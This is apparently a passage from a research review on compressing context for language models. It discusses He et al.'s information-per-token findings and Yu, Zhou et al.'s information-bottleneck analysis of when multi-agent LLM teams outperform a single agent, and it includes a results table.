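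He and colleagues recommend optimising for information per token. Their 7-billion-parameter compressor conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but its summaries were 4.6 times shorter, so the total information rose by only about a fifth. When they asked the compressors for three, six or nine sentences, the shorter summaries had more information per token, but accuracy hardly changed. More information per token therefore doesn't seem to improve accuracy, and the two may be correlated mainly because larger models do better on both. The strongest correlation they report (−0.84) is between mutual information and how poorly a model predicts text from web pages, not accuracy on questions.

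In the study by He et al., the compressor receives the question before it writes its summary. The results are therefore better evidence for task-specific summaries than for general-purpose ones, although He et al. call their measure task-independent. Predictors did no better with compressors from their own model family, which suggests that the summaries didn't rely on conventions specific to one family.

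### When several agents beat one

Agents in a team have to pass on their progress in messages, while a single agent can keep everything in one context. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* that this is the main difference between the two. If messages could be any length, each agent could pass on its full context and the team could reproduce whatever a single agent would do. Short messages spare the next agent clutter but may leave out something it needs.

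They express this with the task version of the IB. Let *C* be the first agent's full context, *M* the message it passes on and *Y* the result that the next agent has to produce. A message costs $I(C;M)-\beta I(M;Y)$, and passing on the full context costs $H(C)-\beta I(C;Y)$. The difference is the gain from compression:

$$\text{gain}\;=\;H(C\mid M)\;-\;\beta\,\big[I(C;Y)-I(M;Y)\big]$$

The first term is the information that the message drops, and the bracket is the part of that information the next agent needed. All the quantities are also conditioned on the next agent's instructions. Yu and colleagues treat *β* as a measure of the next agent's ability, since a stronger model can find the relevant information in a cluttered context and so gains less from compression.

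The formula follows from the choice of objective and doesn't establish anything about success rates. It counts every dropped bit as a benefit, whether or not that bit would have distracted an agent. Yu and colleagues set both *β* and the amount of information a message must contain for each task by judgement, without estimating either.

They compared the team with a single agent that followed the same sequence of subtasks but kept the full context. The table shows the team's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, with the models in order of strength.

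| Task | What a message must contain (assigned) | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | Little | +0.194 | +0.157 | +0.023 |
| Collecting information | Little | +0.079 | +0.063 | +0.028 |
| Travel plans, common sense | Little | +0.011 | +0.183 | +0.028 |
| Online shopping | More | +0.080 | +0.086 | −0.003 |
| Travel plans, strict constraints | More | +0.017 | +0.161 | −0.233 |
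| Office software | Most | −0.005 | −0.086 | −0.014 |

The broad pattern fits the theory. Teams always gained when a short message was enough, and the strongest model lost on all three tasks that needed a longer one. The theory also predicts that gains shrink steadily as models get stronger, but in four of the six rows the middle model had the largest gain or loss. For travel plans, this may be because the weakest model hardly ever succeeded.

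The comparison also overstates the benefit of teams, because a single agent can do worse when it has to follow a fixed sequence of subtasks. On household tasks, the strongest model scored 0.903 when it planned for itself, about the same as the team's 0.895, but only 0.709 when it was given the team's instructions in one shared context. For the weakest model, working in a team raised success from 0.366 to 0.545.

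Yu and colleagues also tested whether lost information matters by removing necessary details, such as an object's location or a product's price, from the messages while leaving the division of work unchanged. On household tasks, success fell by 1.5 percentage points for the two weaker models and by 5.2 for the strongest. In online shopping, it fell by 7.8 points for GPT-4o-mini but only 1.0 for the strongest model. The smallest of these drops could be noise, and even the larger ones are modest given what the messages left out. The next agent can often look up such details itself, so a poor summary may add steps more often than it causes failure.
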